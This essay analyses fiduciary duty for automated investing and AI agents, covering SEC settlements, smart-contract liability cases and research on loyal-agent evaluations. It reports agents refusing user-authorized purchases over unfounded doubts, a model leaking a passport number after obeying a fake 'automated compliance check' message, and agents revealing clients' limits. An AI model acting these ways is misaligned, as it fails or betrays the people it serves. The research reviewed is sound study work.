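US regulators have applied duties of this kind to automated investing in several settlements. Two of them involved software meant to save clients tax through tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has fallen, using the loss to reduce tax on gains elsewhere, and buying something similar to stay invested. If Ana sets a $1,000 loss against a $1,000 gain taxed at 15%, she saves $150 that year. She loses that saving, at least temporarily, if she buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale, which is called a wash sale.

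Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, told clients that it would monitor their accounts for wash sales. In December 2018, the SEC found that it had not, and that over more than three years wash sales had occurred in at least 31% of enrolled accounts. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered improper advertising and undisclosed payments to bloggers who referred clients.

Betterment, a competitor, paid $9 million in April 2023. It had switched its software from scanning accounts every day to every other day without telling clients. It also failed to disclose a programming constraint that affected some clients, and two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting some losses. The SEC counted more than 25,000 affected accounts between 2016 and 2019 and about $4 million in lost tax benefits, an average of at most $160 per account.

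Both orders were largely about what the firms told their clients. Scanning every second day is not obviously careless, and Betterment might have avoided the problem by announcing the change. The coding errors are closer to a failure of care, because $160 is too little for most clients to notice, and only the firm could have found the errors by testing.

### Two Sigma's unprotected models

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, uses computer models to decide its trades. According to the SEC's January 2025 order, employees had realized by March 2019 that too many people could change the models' settings without approval. The firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make trades it would not otherwise have made. Some funds did better as a result and others did worse.

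Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out, and agreed to $90 million in penalties. Part of the case concerned agreements that could have discouraged departing employees from reporting misconduct. Federal prosecutors charged the employee with fraud in September 2025, alleging that he changed the models to increase his pay.

The Two Sigma settlement is the clearest of the three on care, because the SEC treated the failure to fix a known weakness as a breach of fiduciary duty in itself. Prompt injection, which can hijack a software agent, is also a known weakness. If an adviser's engineers had warned about it and the adviser still let an agent read any website and trade without limits, the adviser would be in much the same position as Two Sigma. But all three firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge tested the SEC's reasoning.

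### Tyndaris: the trial that never happened

A London court nearly had to decide what the duty of care requires when AI runs a fund. Samathur Li, a Hong Kong investor, agreed to let the investment manager Tyndaris trade $2.5 billion using K1, a system that read news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict the price of US stock futures. About $250 million was Li's own cash and the rest was borrowed, Bloomberg reported in 2019. On February 14, 2018, K1 lost $20.5 million, about 8% of Li's cash, when the market triggered a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price reaches a set level.

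Li's company halted the trading. Tyndaris sued it for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and the company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how thoroughly it had been tested. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit. The parties settled before trial.

The loss alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a carefully built system can also lose 8% in a day. Li's company based its claim mainly on what people at Tyndaris had said about K1, much as the SEC did in its cases against Wealthfront and Betterment. Such statements are easier to prove than careless design. To show that K1 itself fell below a reasonable standard, the company would have needed experts to explain why K1 placed that order and what a competent system would have done.

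### Judging software that has no intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, address the standard of care in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A program that invents an accusation has no such mental state, so a company might escape liability just by using software to make the statement.

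Ayres and Balkin propose judging the people and companies behind the software by objective standards. The law already has several such standards. It can presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

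The duty of care needs little change to fit the proposal, because it is already objective. The SEC can also prove a breach of section 206(2), one of the Advisers Act's main antifraud provisions, by showing negligence. The proposal would matter more for claims that require intent, such as most private suits for securities fraud.

It leaves open what reasonable care requires of a provider. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Fiduciary cases rarely use the formula, but it helps here. Suppose a provider has 20,000 customers, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $4,000 because the agent misreads a price. The expected loss is

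20,000 × 0.001 × $4,000 = $80,000 a year.

If a check that rejects absurd prices costs $10,000 a year, a provider that leaves it out is careless. Even if its agent makes fewer mistakes than human brokers do, that does not excuse a mistake the provider could have prevented so cheaply.

### What the SEC expects of supervisors

SEC officials have said that firms must supervise AI, but not how much checking is enough. In a January 2026 speech titled *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, the SEC's director of investment management, recommended AI agents for proxy voting, in which advisers cast their clients' votes at company meetings. He added that advisers must train the agents and review their output, and that AI should enhance human judgment without replacing it. He was giving his own views, not the Commission's.

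Daly also questioned advisers whose votes on important matters nearly always match an outside consultant's standard positions, and said that overriding a default takes a lot of effort. The same criticism would apply to an employee who approves every trade the software proposes. In February, Daly said that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI but "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He said the industry had already learned to manage algorithmic models with disclosures and compliance procedures.

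Examiners have been more specific about what they will look at. Their priorities for 2026 included advisers' policies for monitoring AI, including in trading, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The priorities for fiscal 2027, which the SEC (2026) announced on October 23, list "super intelligence" among the emerging technologies. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) notes that this term replaces "artificial intelligence". The document creates no new rules, and examiners will assess whether a firm's use of AI fits its existing fiduciary, compliance and supervisory duties, according to *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026). By November the SEC was asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI, according to *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (InvestmentNews,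 2026).

In a 2026 survey, 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points in a year (Almazora, 2026, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*). Randall quotes a compliance consultant, Leila Shaver, as saying the SEC already requires a human to review anything a firm creates with AI. Her claim goes further than Daly's remark.

A rule like that would also work badly for trading. Suppose a software agent proposes 1,000 trades, of which 20 are bad and would cost clients $50 each. A human reviewer stops half of the bad trades but also blocks 5% of the 980 good ones, and each good trade blocked costs clients $5 in missed gains.

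| | Bad trades that go through | Good trades blocked | Cost to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | $1,000 |
| A person reviews every trade | 10 | 49 | $745 |

The reviewer makes more wrong decisions than the software, 59 against 20, yet saves clients $255, because blocking a good trade costs less than letting a bad one through. That saving is about 25 cents per trade, which is too little to pay for a proper check. Automatic limits on every trade, with a person reviewing the largest and most unusual ones, would probably be better care than having a person glance at all of them.

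### Can it be careless not to use AI?

If software becomes reliably better than people at managing money, a trustee who insists on working without it might be careless. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Their captains would have heard the forecast and taken shelter if they had had working radios, but most tug owners did not supply them. Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

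Ryan Abbott, a law professor, applied this reasoning to computers in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He proposed that once computers are safer than people at a task, courts should eventually hold people to the computer's standard. A person who made an error the computer would have avoided would then be negligent.

Courts have been more lenient on a similar question in investment law. Over long periods, most professional stock pickers do worse than a cheap index fund that holds the whole market, yet courts have not concluded that hiring a stock picker is imprudent in itself. The prudent investor rule requires a reasonable process, and more than one can be reasonable.

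Fiduciaries have much less latitude when an alternative is better in every respect. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), managers of a workplace retirement plan had offered employees retail versions of certain mutual funds when cheaper versions of essentially the same investments were available. The US Supreme Court held that the managers had a continuing duty to monitor the plan's investments and remove imprudent ones.

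AI that checks for errors looks more like the cheaper fund in *Tibble*. If a program can detect wash sales, duplicate orders or forged payment instructions at almost no cost, an adviser who misses them when checking by hand will find it hard to justify not using it. Choosing investments is different, because a good record may be luck, and a system that did well in one market may fail in the next. Randall reports research by DeepVest in which general-purpose AI tools fell short on about 85% of real investment tasks. DeepVest sells a competing product to advisers, and tests of this kind go out of date within months, so the figure is weak evidence about the best systems now. A trustee doesn't need to settle which system is best. If Ana buys her nephew a cheap, diversified fund that suits his needs and reviews it every year, she will almost certainly have met the standard without using AI.

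## Assets held by smart contracts: who answers when no one is in charge

The duties of loyalty and care help Ana only if she can name a person or company that owes them. That is hardest when her software agent has put her $10,000 into a lending pool, because the pool is a program. Whether anyone is responsible for the pool depends partly on whether anyone can still change its code.

### How a contract holds and releases tokens

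Because the pool has no private key, its tokens move only when someone sends it a transaction, for which the sender pays the network a fee. Ana's stablecoin is itself a smart contract, with a table showing how many tokens each address has. When her agent makes the deposit, the pool's code moves 10,000 tokens in that table from her address to the pool's. It then records her shares in the pool, in this example 10,000 shares at $1 each. When she withdraws, the code pays her

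(her shares ÷ all shares) × the pool's assets.

If there are 40 million shares and interest has raised the pool's assets to $42 million, a depositor who redeems 10,000 shares gets $10,500. The code checks only that the request has a valid signature for the address that holds the shares.

Nobody can edit code that is already on a blockchain, so developers who want to make changes later use a proxy contract, as Katten's *Smart Contracts Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* explains. Users send their transactions to the proxy, which typically holds the tokens but takes its rules from a second contract. Anyone with the administrator key can switch the proxy to a different set of rules, including rules that send every token to a thief. Some projects require several people to sign a change, or delay it for a few days so that users can withdraw first. Developers can also permanently give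 up the key.

Even an unchangeable pool may contain tokens that someone else controls. After the US Treasury sanctioned the crypto service Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the sanctioned addresses.

### Van Loon: code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash makes crypto transfers hard to trace. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, in a pool with other people's deposits and receives a password. Later the user uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. The developers could originally change the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

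The Treasury prohibited Americans from dealing with the Tornado Cash pools because North Korean hackers had used them to launder stolen crypto. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, an opinion by Willett (2024).

The sanctions statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that an owner must have some control over it, such as the power to keep others out. He concluded that the unchangeable pools are not property because nobody can alter or delete them or stop anyone from using them.

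The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services. The court replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user of these pools has no other party to contract with. It also said that a service involves human effort, whereas the code is a tool. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers to sell to anybody who puts in a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it.

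Ownership depends less on control than the opinion suggests. If Ana drops her ring into the sea, she loses control of it but still owns it. The better argument is that nobody had a legal right to exclude others from the pools either, because the developers had published the code for everyone and given up any role in running it.

The ruling covers the unchangeable contracts but not the changeable ones around them, such as the register of middlemen who pay users' network fees. It also concerns the program, not the tokens inside it, so ether in a pool can still belong to somebody, and nothing in the opinion would take Ana's $10,000 away from her. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction.

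The ruling also did not protect the people who wrote the code. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but that August a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaching sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

### Risley v. Uniswap: developers who kept the website

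Uniswap is an exchange made of smart contracts, on which anyone can create a token and open a pool to trade it. Its main trading contracts cannot be changed, but the company behind it, Uniswap Labs, runs the website that most people know. Investors who had bought worthless tokens on Uniswap could not identify the issuers, so in 2022 they sued Uniswap Labs and its chief executive, Hayden Adams, among others.

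Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the case in 2023. She found that the smart contracts could operate lawfully and compared the suit to blaming a payment app for a drug deal, according to Latham & Watkins' *Andreessen Horowitz Crypto Org Escape Scam Token Suit*. In February 2025 the appeals court upheld her decision on the federal securities claims but sent the state-law claims back to her. The court wrote that it "defies logic" to hold the contracts' developers liable for a stranger's misuse of them, according to Matos (2026), *US judge rules crypto platforms aren’t responsible when scammers use them*.

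On March 2, 2026, Failla dismissed those too, and the plaintiffs cannot file them again in her court. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* (2026) explains her reasons. Under New York law, someone who aids a fraud is liable only if he actually knows of it and gives it substantial assistance. The defendants' general warnings about scams did not show that they knew about these tokens. Creating a place where fraud could happen was not substantial assistance, since frauds were only part of what happened there. The unjust enrichment claim failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that the defendants had collected any fees during the period in question. The consumer protection claims failed partly because the defendants had themselves warned of the risk. Matos noted that the plaintiffs could still appeal.

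Uniswap Labs couldn't close a scammer's pool, but it could have hidden the token on its own website. That control was not enough to make it liable, because the claims depended on what the defendants knew and did rather than what they could have prevented. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) compares the reasoning to *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their services.

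Matos expects plaintiffs to target websites that feature or recommend particular tokens, since a recommendation suggests both knowledge and assistance. A software agent goes further and buys the token. If Ana asks for a good investment and her agent buys a scam token on Uniswap, Uniswap Labs can still say that it only built the market. The agent's provider would struggle to say the same, because its program chose the token. Ana would still have to prove actual knowledge to show that the provider aided the fraud, so a claim that it advised her carelessly is more promising.

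### Tulip Trading: do developers owe coin owners loyalty?

Bitcoin has no administrator key, but a few people hold the passwords to the database where its software is published. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had taken the keys to its bitcoin, then worth about $4 billion. In England, it sued the developers of four versions of Bitcoin, arguing that they had a fiduciary duty to write a patch that would move the coins to an address it controlled.

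In 2022 a High Court judge, Sarah Falk, ruled that the claim had no realistic prospect of success. The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in February 2023. The leading judgment, by Birss (2023), in *Tulip v Van der Laan*, sets out the argument for a duty in steps:

1. Anyone can propose a change to the software, but only the developers can adopt it. They therefore make decisions about other people's property.
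2. Owners cannot avoid relying on them, so they have arguably entrusted their coins to the developers.
3. Developers should not be free to add a feature that benefits themselves and makes the owners' coins less secure. A duty to put the owners first in this way looks fiduciary.
4. If a user reports a bug, only the developers can fix it. They may therefore have a duty to act as well as a duty to refrain.
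5. That duty might extend to rescuing stolen coins once a court has decided who owns them.

Falk had objected that owners do not entrust their property to a changing group of programmers they may be unable to identify. The developers had not promised to keep working. The patch would help one owner, while others might have chosen bitcoin because nobody can move a coin without its private key. If the developers moved the coins, a rival claimant might sue them in another country. The developers added that the computers running the network might reject the patch, which could split the currency in two. Linklaters' *Bitcoin network developers may owe fiduciary duty to users* also raises the concern that everyone who had lost a key might sue.

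Birss replied that trustees often have to favour one beneficiary over another and are still fiduciaries. The parties disputed whether the developers control the network, and only a trial could settle that. The Court of Appeal therefore decided only that the claim was arguable enough to be tried, not that developers owe a duty.

The fourth and fifth steps are the hardest to accept. A duty not to sabotage other people's property does not imply a duty to rescue it, and an English court could impose the first through ordinary tort law without calling anyone a fiduciary. The classic test for a fiduciary also depends on whether the person undertook to act for someone else, and volunteers who publish free software have undertaken very little. The argument applies much better to a company that keeps the administrator key to a lending pool, because the company has usually invited people to deposit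 and no network of computers can reject its changes.

No trial took place. In March 2024 another High Court judge, James Mellor, ruled in a related case that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, despite his long-standing claim to be. Tulip dropped its suit on April 16, a few days before it had to hand over documents. Mellor (2024) wrote in *COPA v Wright Judgment* that it was "highly likely" that a trial would have found the claim fraudulent. Tulip said it had acquired the bitcoin in 2011, but Wright did not acquire Tulip until 2014, and he had forged many documents to support his story.

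The fraud does not affect the legal argument, which an honest victim could still make. But the case shows how a broad duty could burden developers. Two of them, private individuals who had never had contact with Wright, spent nearly three years defending themselves, even though they worked on a currency that did not exist at the time of the alleged hack.

### bZx, Ooki and Lido: control by vote

Some projects give control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote with tokens on how to run a set of smart contracts. Many DAOs never register as a company, which can hurt their members. Under US law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to, and each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts.

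bZx was a crypto lending service whose founders transferred control from their company to a DAO in August 2021. That November a developer fell for a phishing email, and a hacker used the stolen keys to take about $55 million. The DAO offered victims compensation partly in tokens that it would buy back over time, according to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023). Some victims sued in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, arguing that everyone who held the voting token was a partner. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let their negligence claim against several token holders proceed.

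By then bZx had become Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, had settled with the founders and sued the DAO for offering leveraged trading without registering. Ooki had no office where the CFTC could deliver the lawsuit, so the judge let it use the chat box on Ooki's website and an online forum. The judge also held that a DAO can be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose. Nobody came to court to defend Ooki, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The judgment shows that a group cannot avoid a lawsuit by running its business with code. It gives less guidance on who belongs to the group, because nobody contested the CFTC's account and the penalty was against the DAO, not individual voters.

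*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) concerned a service that lets people earn rewards by committing ether to help run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's voting tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss, and sued, claiming that they were unregistered securities. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected an argument, made by a company that some token holders had formed, that Lido was only software and could not be sued, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out*. He let Samuels pursue the claim that three large investors were partners in Lido, because Samuels alleged that they "took an active role in its management or intended to do so", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports. He dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, which had praised Lido publicly, because Samuels had not alleged that it was involved enough in running Lido, according to Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido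 DAO*.

The decision dismissed Robot Ventures and only allowed the case to continue, so Harris Sliwoski's *The DAO of Joint Liability* goes too far in reading it as making individual token holders liable for all of Lido's debts. But people who vote still face a real risk. Suppose a DAO owes $50 million and has $20 million. If Ana is a partner with a 0.001% share, her fair portion of the missing $30 million is $300. Once the DAO's own money has run out, a creditor can demand the full $30 million from her and leave her to recover the rest from the other partners. In practice, the creditor would pursue an investment fund first.

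Ana could become a partner without knowing it. Lending pools often reward depositors with voting tokens, and a software agent she told to "grow my $10,000" could collect the tokens and vote for whatever raises the yield. If a court treats the agent's votes as hers, she has taken part in governance, so she should tell the agent not to vote.

### A software agent with the administrator key

AI agents can already swap tokens and administer decentralized decisions, as Klungness and Rosenthal describe in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*. Suppose the company that runs Ana's lending pool gives the administrator key to a similar agent so that it can pause the pool if an attack starts at 3 a.m. One night the agent mistakes an ordinary price drop for an attack and installs faulty new code, and Ana's $10,000 disappears.

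*Van Loon* would not help the company because the pool can be changed. The agent is not a person, so a court would look for whoever can take the key back or shut the agent down, which here is the company. The closest precedent is the argument in *Tulip*. It applies in its strongest form because the company chose to keep power over other people's money and chose how to use it. No US court has to follow *Tulip*, but Ana may not need a fiduciary duty at all. Klungness and Rosenthal expect negligence and product liability claims against companies that deploy such agents. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, but the bZx victims' claim survived a motion to dismiss.

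If a DAO had voted to install the agent, *Lido* and *bZx* would be more relevant, and the members who voted would be most at risk. *Risley* would protect a programmer who had only written general software that the pool used, but it would protect the company less. If someone used the pool for fraud, though, the company might argue that only its agent had noticed, which raises the same problem about a program's knowledge as *Quoine*.

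The hardest case is an agent that nobody can stop. Its developers might lock the key inside secure hardware and destroy their own access. No person could then change the pool, as in *Van Loon*, but the agent still could, so Ana's money would be less safe than in a pool with fixed code. A court could first ask who can shut the agent down, just as it could ask who can unplug a vending machine. Somebody probably pays for the agent's server and could shut it down. Even if nobody could, the developers chose to release an agent with power over other people's money, and a court can judge whether that was careless at the time.

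### Is control the common thread?

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that liability follows control.

| Case | Control that remained | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Loon* | None over the pools | The Treasury could not block the pools | Whether anyone could own the code |
| *Risley* | The website, but not the trading contracts | Developers not liable | Knowledge and assistance |
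| *Tulip* | Disputed power over software updates | Arguable duty, never tried | Power over others' property, and whether the developers had undertaken to use it for them |
| *bZx* and *Lido* | Votes | Claims against some token holders could proceed | Running a business together for profit |
| *Ooki* | Votes | Judgment against the DAO | Whether a group existed, and its failure to appear |

Control explains the outcome in *Van Loon* and much of *Tulip*, but not *Risley*, where the developers won despite having some control. It also fits the partnership cases badly, since a member with 0.001% of the votes has no real control but may still be liable for all of the partnership's debts. *Van Loon* also decided only whether the government could block a program, not whether anyone had to compensate a user.

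Control is a better guide to whom a court can usefully order to act, because only someone with a key can pause a pool or return tokens from it. Whether that person must also pay for Ana's loss depends on what they promised, knew and did.

Making control the only test would also give developers a reason to give up the administrator key, which could make users less safe. Suppose an unchangeable pool has a 2% chance each year of an attack that drains it. An administrator with a key could stop half of those attacks, but the key adds a 0.5% chance of theft. Ana's expected loss on $10,000 is about $200 a year without the key and $150 with it. If the law made the administrator pay for every loss, developers would still have good reason to give up the key. Making administrators liable only for using the key carelessly or disloyally would weaken that incentive. Developers who give up a key knowing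 of a serious bug should also be liable for that decision.

According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, some legislation requires a DAO's smart contracts to be upgradeable, but a DAO that complies may bring its contracts back within the Treasury's power to impose sanctions.

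## Fiduciary duty as a standard for aligning AI agents

The law described so far mostly determines who pays after Ana has lost money. Some researchers want to use fiduciary duty earlier, to guide what her software agent does. They see this as a contribution to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Why instructions run out

Suppose Ana tells her agent to maximize her expected wealth at retirement. It can choose a safe fund that will turn her $10,000 into $25,000, or a gamble with a 10% chance of paying $300,000 and otherwise nothing. The agent takes the gamble because it pays $30,000 on average, even though Ana has a 90% chance of retiring with nothing.

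*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023), a paper from Stanford's center for legal informatics, describes a similar investor who tries to fix her instruction to an AI. She asks it to maximize her chance of having a comfortable minimum of wealth. It builds a fortune on paper that she can't turn into cash without destroying its value. In a more extreme version, it bets against certain shares and then causes a plane crash that lowers their price. Nay proposes adding the words "serve as a fiduciary to me" to the instruction.

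The argument behind those words has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can write an instruction that covers every situation an agent will meet.
2. People who hire other people have the same problem, and fiduciary law helps by requiring the person they hire to act in their interest where the contract has a gap.
3. Judges have applied this standard for centuries, and their decisions record what it required in particular situations.
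4. AI models can learn the standard from those decisions and apply it to situations nobody listed.
5. So the standard can guide an AI agent where its instructions give out.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets. An instruction like "grow my $10,000" leaves far more open to interpretation than a speed limit does.

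The second premise holds only if fiduciary duty includes care as well as loyalty. Loyalty would stop the agent from favoring its provider, but it wouldn't rule out the retirement gamble, which favors nobody. A careful adviser would avoid the gamble by finding out how much Ana could afford to lose.

The third point is weaker than it sounds. Judges write about disputes, so their opinions describe secret commissions and self-dealing in detail but rarely describe an adviser who did the job well. Judges also disagree with each other, as when the House of Lords split three to two in *Boardman* on whether a man who had acted honestly could keep his profit.

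The fourth premise is a testable claim about AI models. It also conflates knowing what loyalty requires with acting loyally, since a swindler may know exactly what loyalty requires and still cheat a client.

Nay compares rules, such as "do not invest in that company", with standards, such as "invest as a fiduciary to me". Among people, a standard is easy to write but hard to follow, because nobody is sure what a court will decide. Nay argues that the reverse is true for AI, because a standard is hard to teach a model but easy for the model to apply everywhere once learned. That works only if the model learns the standard as a court would apply it.

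### From a prompt to a duty on developers

Nay had argued more generally in *Law Informs Code* (2022) for using legal reasoning and legal data in alignment. The 2023 paper applied that argument to fiduciary duty. It suggested that developers, who often train models on the opinions of human raters, also reward models for actions that a court would approve.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, 2023) turns the idea into a design procedure for organizations that already owe fiduciary duties and want to automate their work. The designer studies the system's context, identifies its principals, works out what is in their best interests, and designs for loyalty to those interests and a suitable level of care. For a robo-adviser, the principal would be Ana, not the fund that pays for a high ranking. Loyalty would mean taking the payment out of the ranking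 formula, and care would mean testing the software against absurd prices. Unlike a phrase in a prompt, this procedure produces decisions that an auditor can check.

Kolt's 2025 account was more pessimistic. Kolt used the economics of agency to explain what goes wrong when one party has discretion and knows more than the other, and doubted that the usual remedies, monitoring and enforcement, would work on software that makes decisions too quickly and obscurely for people to follow. Kolt called for ways to make agents' actions visible and for rules on liability.

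Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty on the developer, meaning whichever firm controls the relevant part of the system. Developers can change an assistant's behavior and memory at will, while users come to rely on the assistant but can't inspect it. Lange argues that the developer also undertakes to act for the user by building an assistant that presents itself as doing so, which invites her to rely on it. This undertaking creates duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor. Discretion over the user's interests wouldn't be enough to create them, since employers have similar discretion over their employees' interests without thereby becoming their fiduciaries.

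If two firms share control of an agent, each owes the duties that match the part it controls. For Robinhood's in-app agent, the model developer would be responsible for how it trained the model, and Robinhood for its own instructions and monitoring.

The undertaking is the easiest step to dispute, because a court might require more than a friendly design, as *Hopcraft* suggests. But Lange's argument is about ethics and how firms should organize themselves, so it doesn't depend on a court agreeing. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) similarly concludes that companies that design chatbots to seem like human advisers take on an adviser's responsibilities.

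On Lange's account, unlike those in the earlier papers, a conflict of interest breaches the duty even if it harms nobody, so improving the model's behavior may not cure it. Suppose a provider earns money on every trade and trains its agent to trade less. Ana is better off, but the same people, with the same incentive, will decide what goes into the next update. Lange would require the firm to eliminate the conflict or, if it can't, to neutralize it, for example by separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who design the assistant. If that fails too, the firm would have to stop the activity.

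### Three separate claims

It is easy to run together three proposals in this literature:

- Developers should train or instruct models to follow the fiduciary standard.
- Evaluators should test models against it.
- The law should hold the firms behind the models to it.

The proposal to hold firms to a fiduciary standard does not depend on whether a model understands anything. The SEC acted against Schwab over its robo-adviser, even though the software had no concept of loyalty. Testing is useful even where no law requires loyalty, because customers can use the results to decide which agents to avoid. Training is worth the effort only if it changes how models behave.

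### Predicting what a court would say

Nay's 2023 experiment was an early test of whether models recognize a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay began with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned such a breach, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 divided each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. After a check for relevance, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

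Three OpenAI models then received only the situation and the action, and predicted whether the court's view was positive or negative. They could also answer "unsure", which was never correct. Text-davinci-003 was right 78% of the time, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27%. Answering "positive" every time would have scored about 50%.

The test is seriously flawed because text-davinci-003 wrote the answers that Nay used to grade it. If it misinterpreted an opinion the same way twice, its answer counted as correct. In one of Nay's examples, about M&T Bank's retirement plan, some steps describe what the plaintiffs alleged, but the labels indicate that the court disapproved of the bank's conduct. The labels may therefore confuse an allegation with a finding. Nay planned to have paralegals check them.

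Models have improved so much since then that their knowledge of the law is probably no longer the weak point in the argument. It is harder to tell whether a model that knows the standard acts on it.

### Forty-seven scenarios

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a written contract and checked whether it kept to the terms. The work is part of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a project with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab to build agents that act in the consumer's best interest. The contract listed duties such as loyalty, care and obedience, and a second file set out what the user had authorized, including spending limits and approved sellers.

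Greenwood wrote 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. Simple programs checked the explicit rules, and another language model judged whether the whole response met the fiduciary standard. The agent offered the user a chance to confirm or correct the transaction in all 47 scenarios. It also passed all three scenarios that tested whether a seller's payment had influenced it, but a model that resisted such payments only half the time would do the same one time in eight.

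The overall judge passed all 7 business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. Greenwood highlights failures in which the agent refused requests the user had authorized, citing doubts about its authority that nothing in the scenario justified. If Ana's agent similarly refused to buy $100 of a stock on her approved list because it wasn't sure she had approved it, it would protect her from an unauthorized trade but be useless to her.

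Greenwood also reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty or care. The report proposes that firms building agents on these models accept limited duties by contract. Software companies that serve law firms often do this already, because sharing a client's secrets with an outsider can destroy their legal protection, while sharing them with the lawyer's own agent need not. Greenwood concludes that companies choose to disclaim such duties and don't have to. That is right, but Ana has much less bargaining power than law firms, which can refuse to buy software without these terms.

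### Agents that bargain

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the agent negotiates for its user with someone who wants her money. The test includes 1,764 negotiations over things like refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. Liu took five duties from the Restatement of Agency and wrote a program to check whether agents met them. An agent succeeded only if it reached the correct outcome, which was sometimes to walk away, without breaching loyalty, exceeding its authority or revealing a confidence.

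Suppose Ana's agent is selling her bicycle. She will accept $300, and the best price a faithful agent could get is $400. Liu scores a deal by how much of that gap the agent wins:

(price − lowest acceptable price) ÷ (best price − lowest acceptable price).

A sale at $370 scores 0.7. A simple rule-following program that Liu wrote for comparison averaged 0.70. When Liu had the program add one sentence revealing the user's limit, its average fell to zero, because the other side then offered exactly that limit, which would be $300 for Ana, and held firm.

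Liu tested 17 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Their success rates in negotiations ranged from 6% to 75%, compared with 92% for the simple program. Of their 13,755 agreements, 48% involved at least one breach. Even the best model, while asking for a $165 credit in a dispute over an internet bill, mentioned that its client needed at least $145, and the deal closed at $145. Another model sent a passport number and home address to the other side after receiving instructions to do so in a message presented as an "automated compliance check".

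In a smaller experiment that bears directly on Nay's remedy, Liu gave one model a checklist of fiduciary duties, and its success rate did not change significantly. A separate program that blocked unauthorized commitments eliminated nearly all of them but didn't prevent leaks of secrets, because it didn't read the messages. For Ana, this suggests putting a spending limit in code rather than in a prompt wherever possible, though secrets are harder to protect that way.

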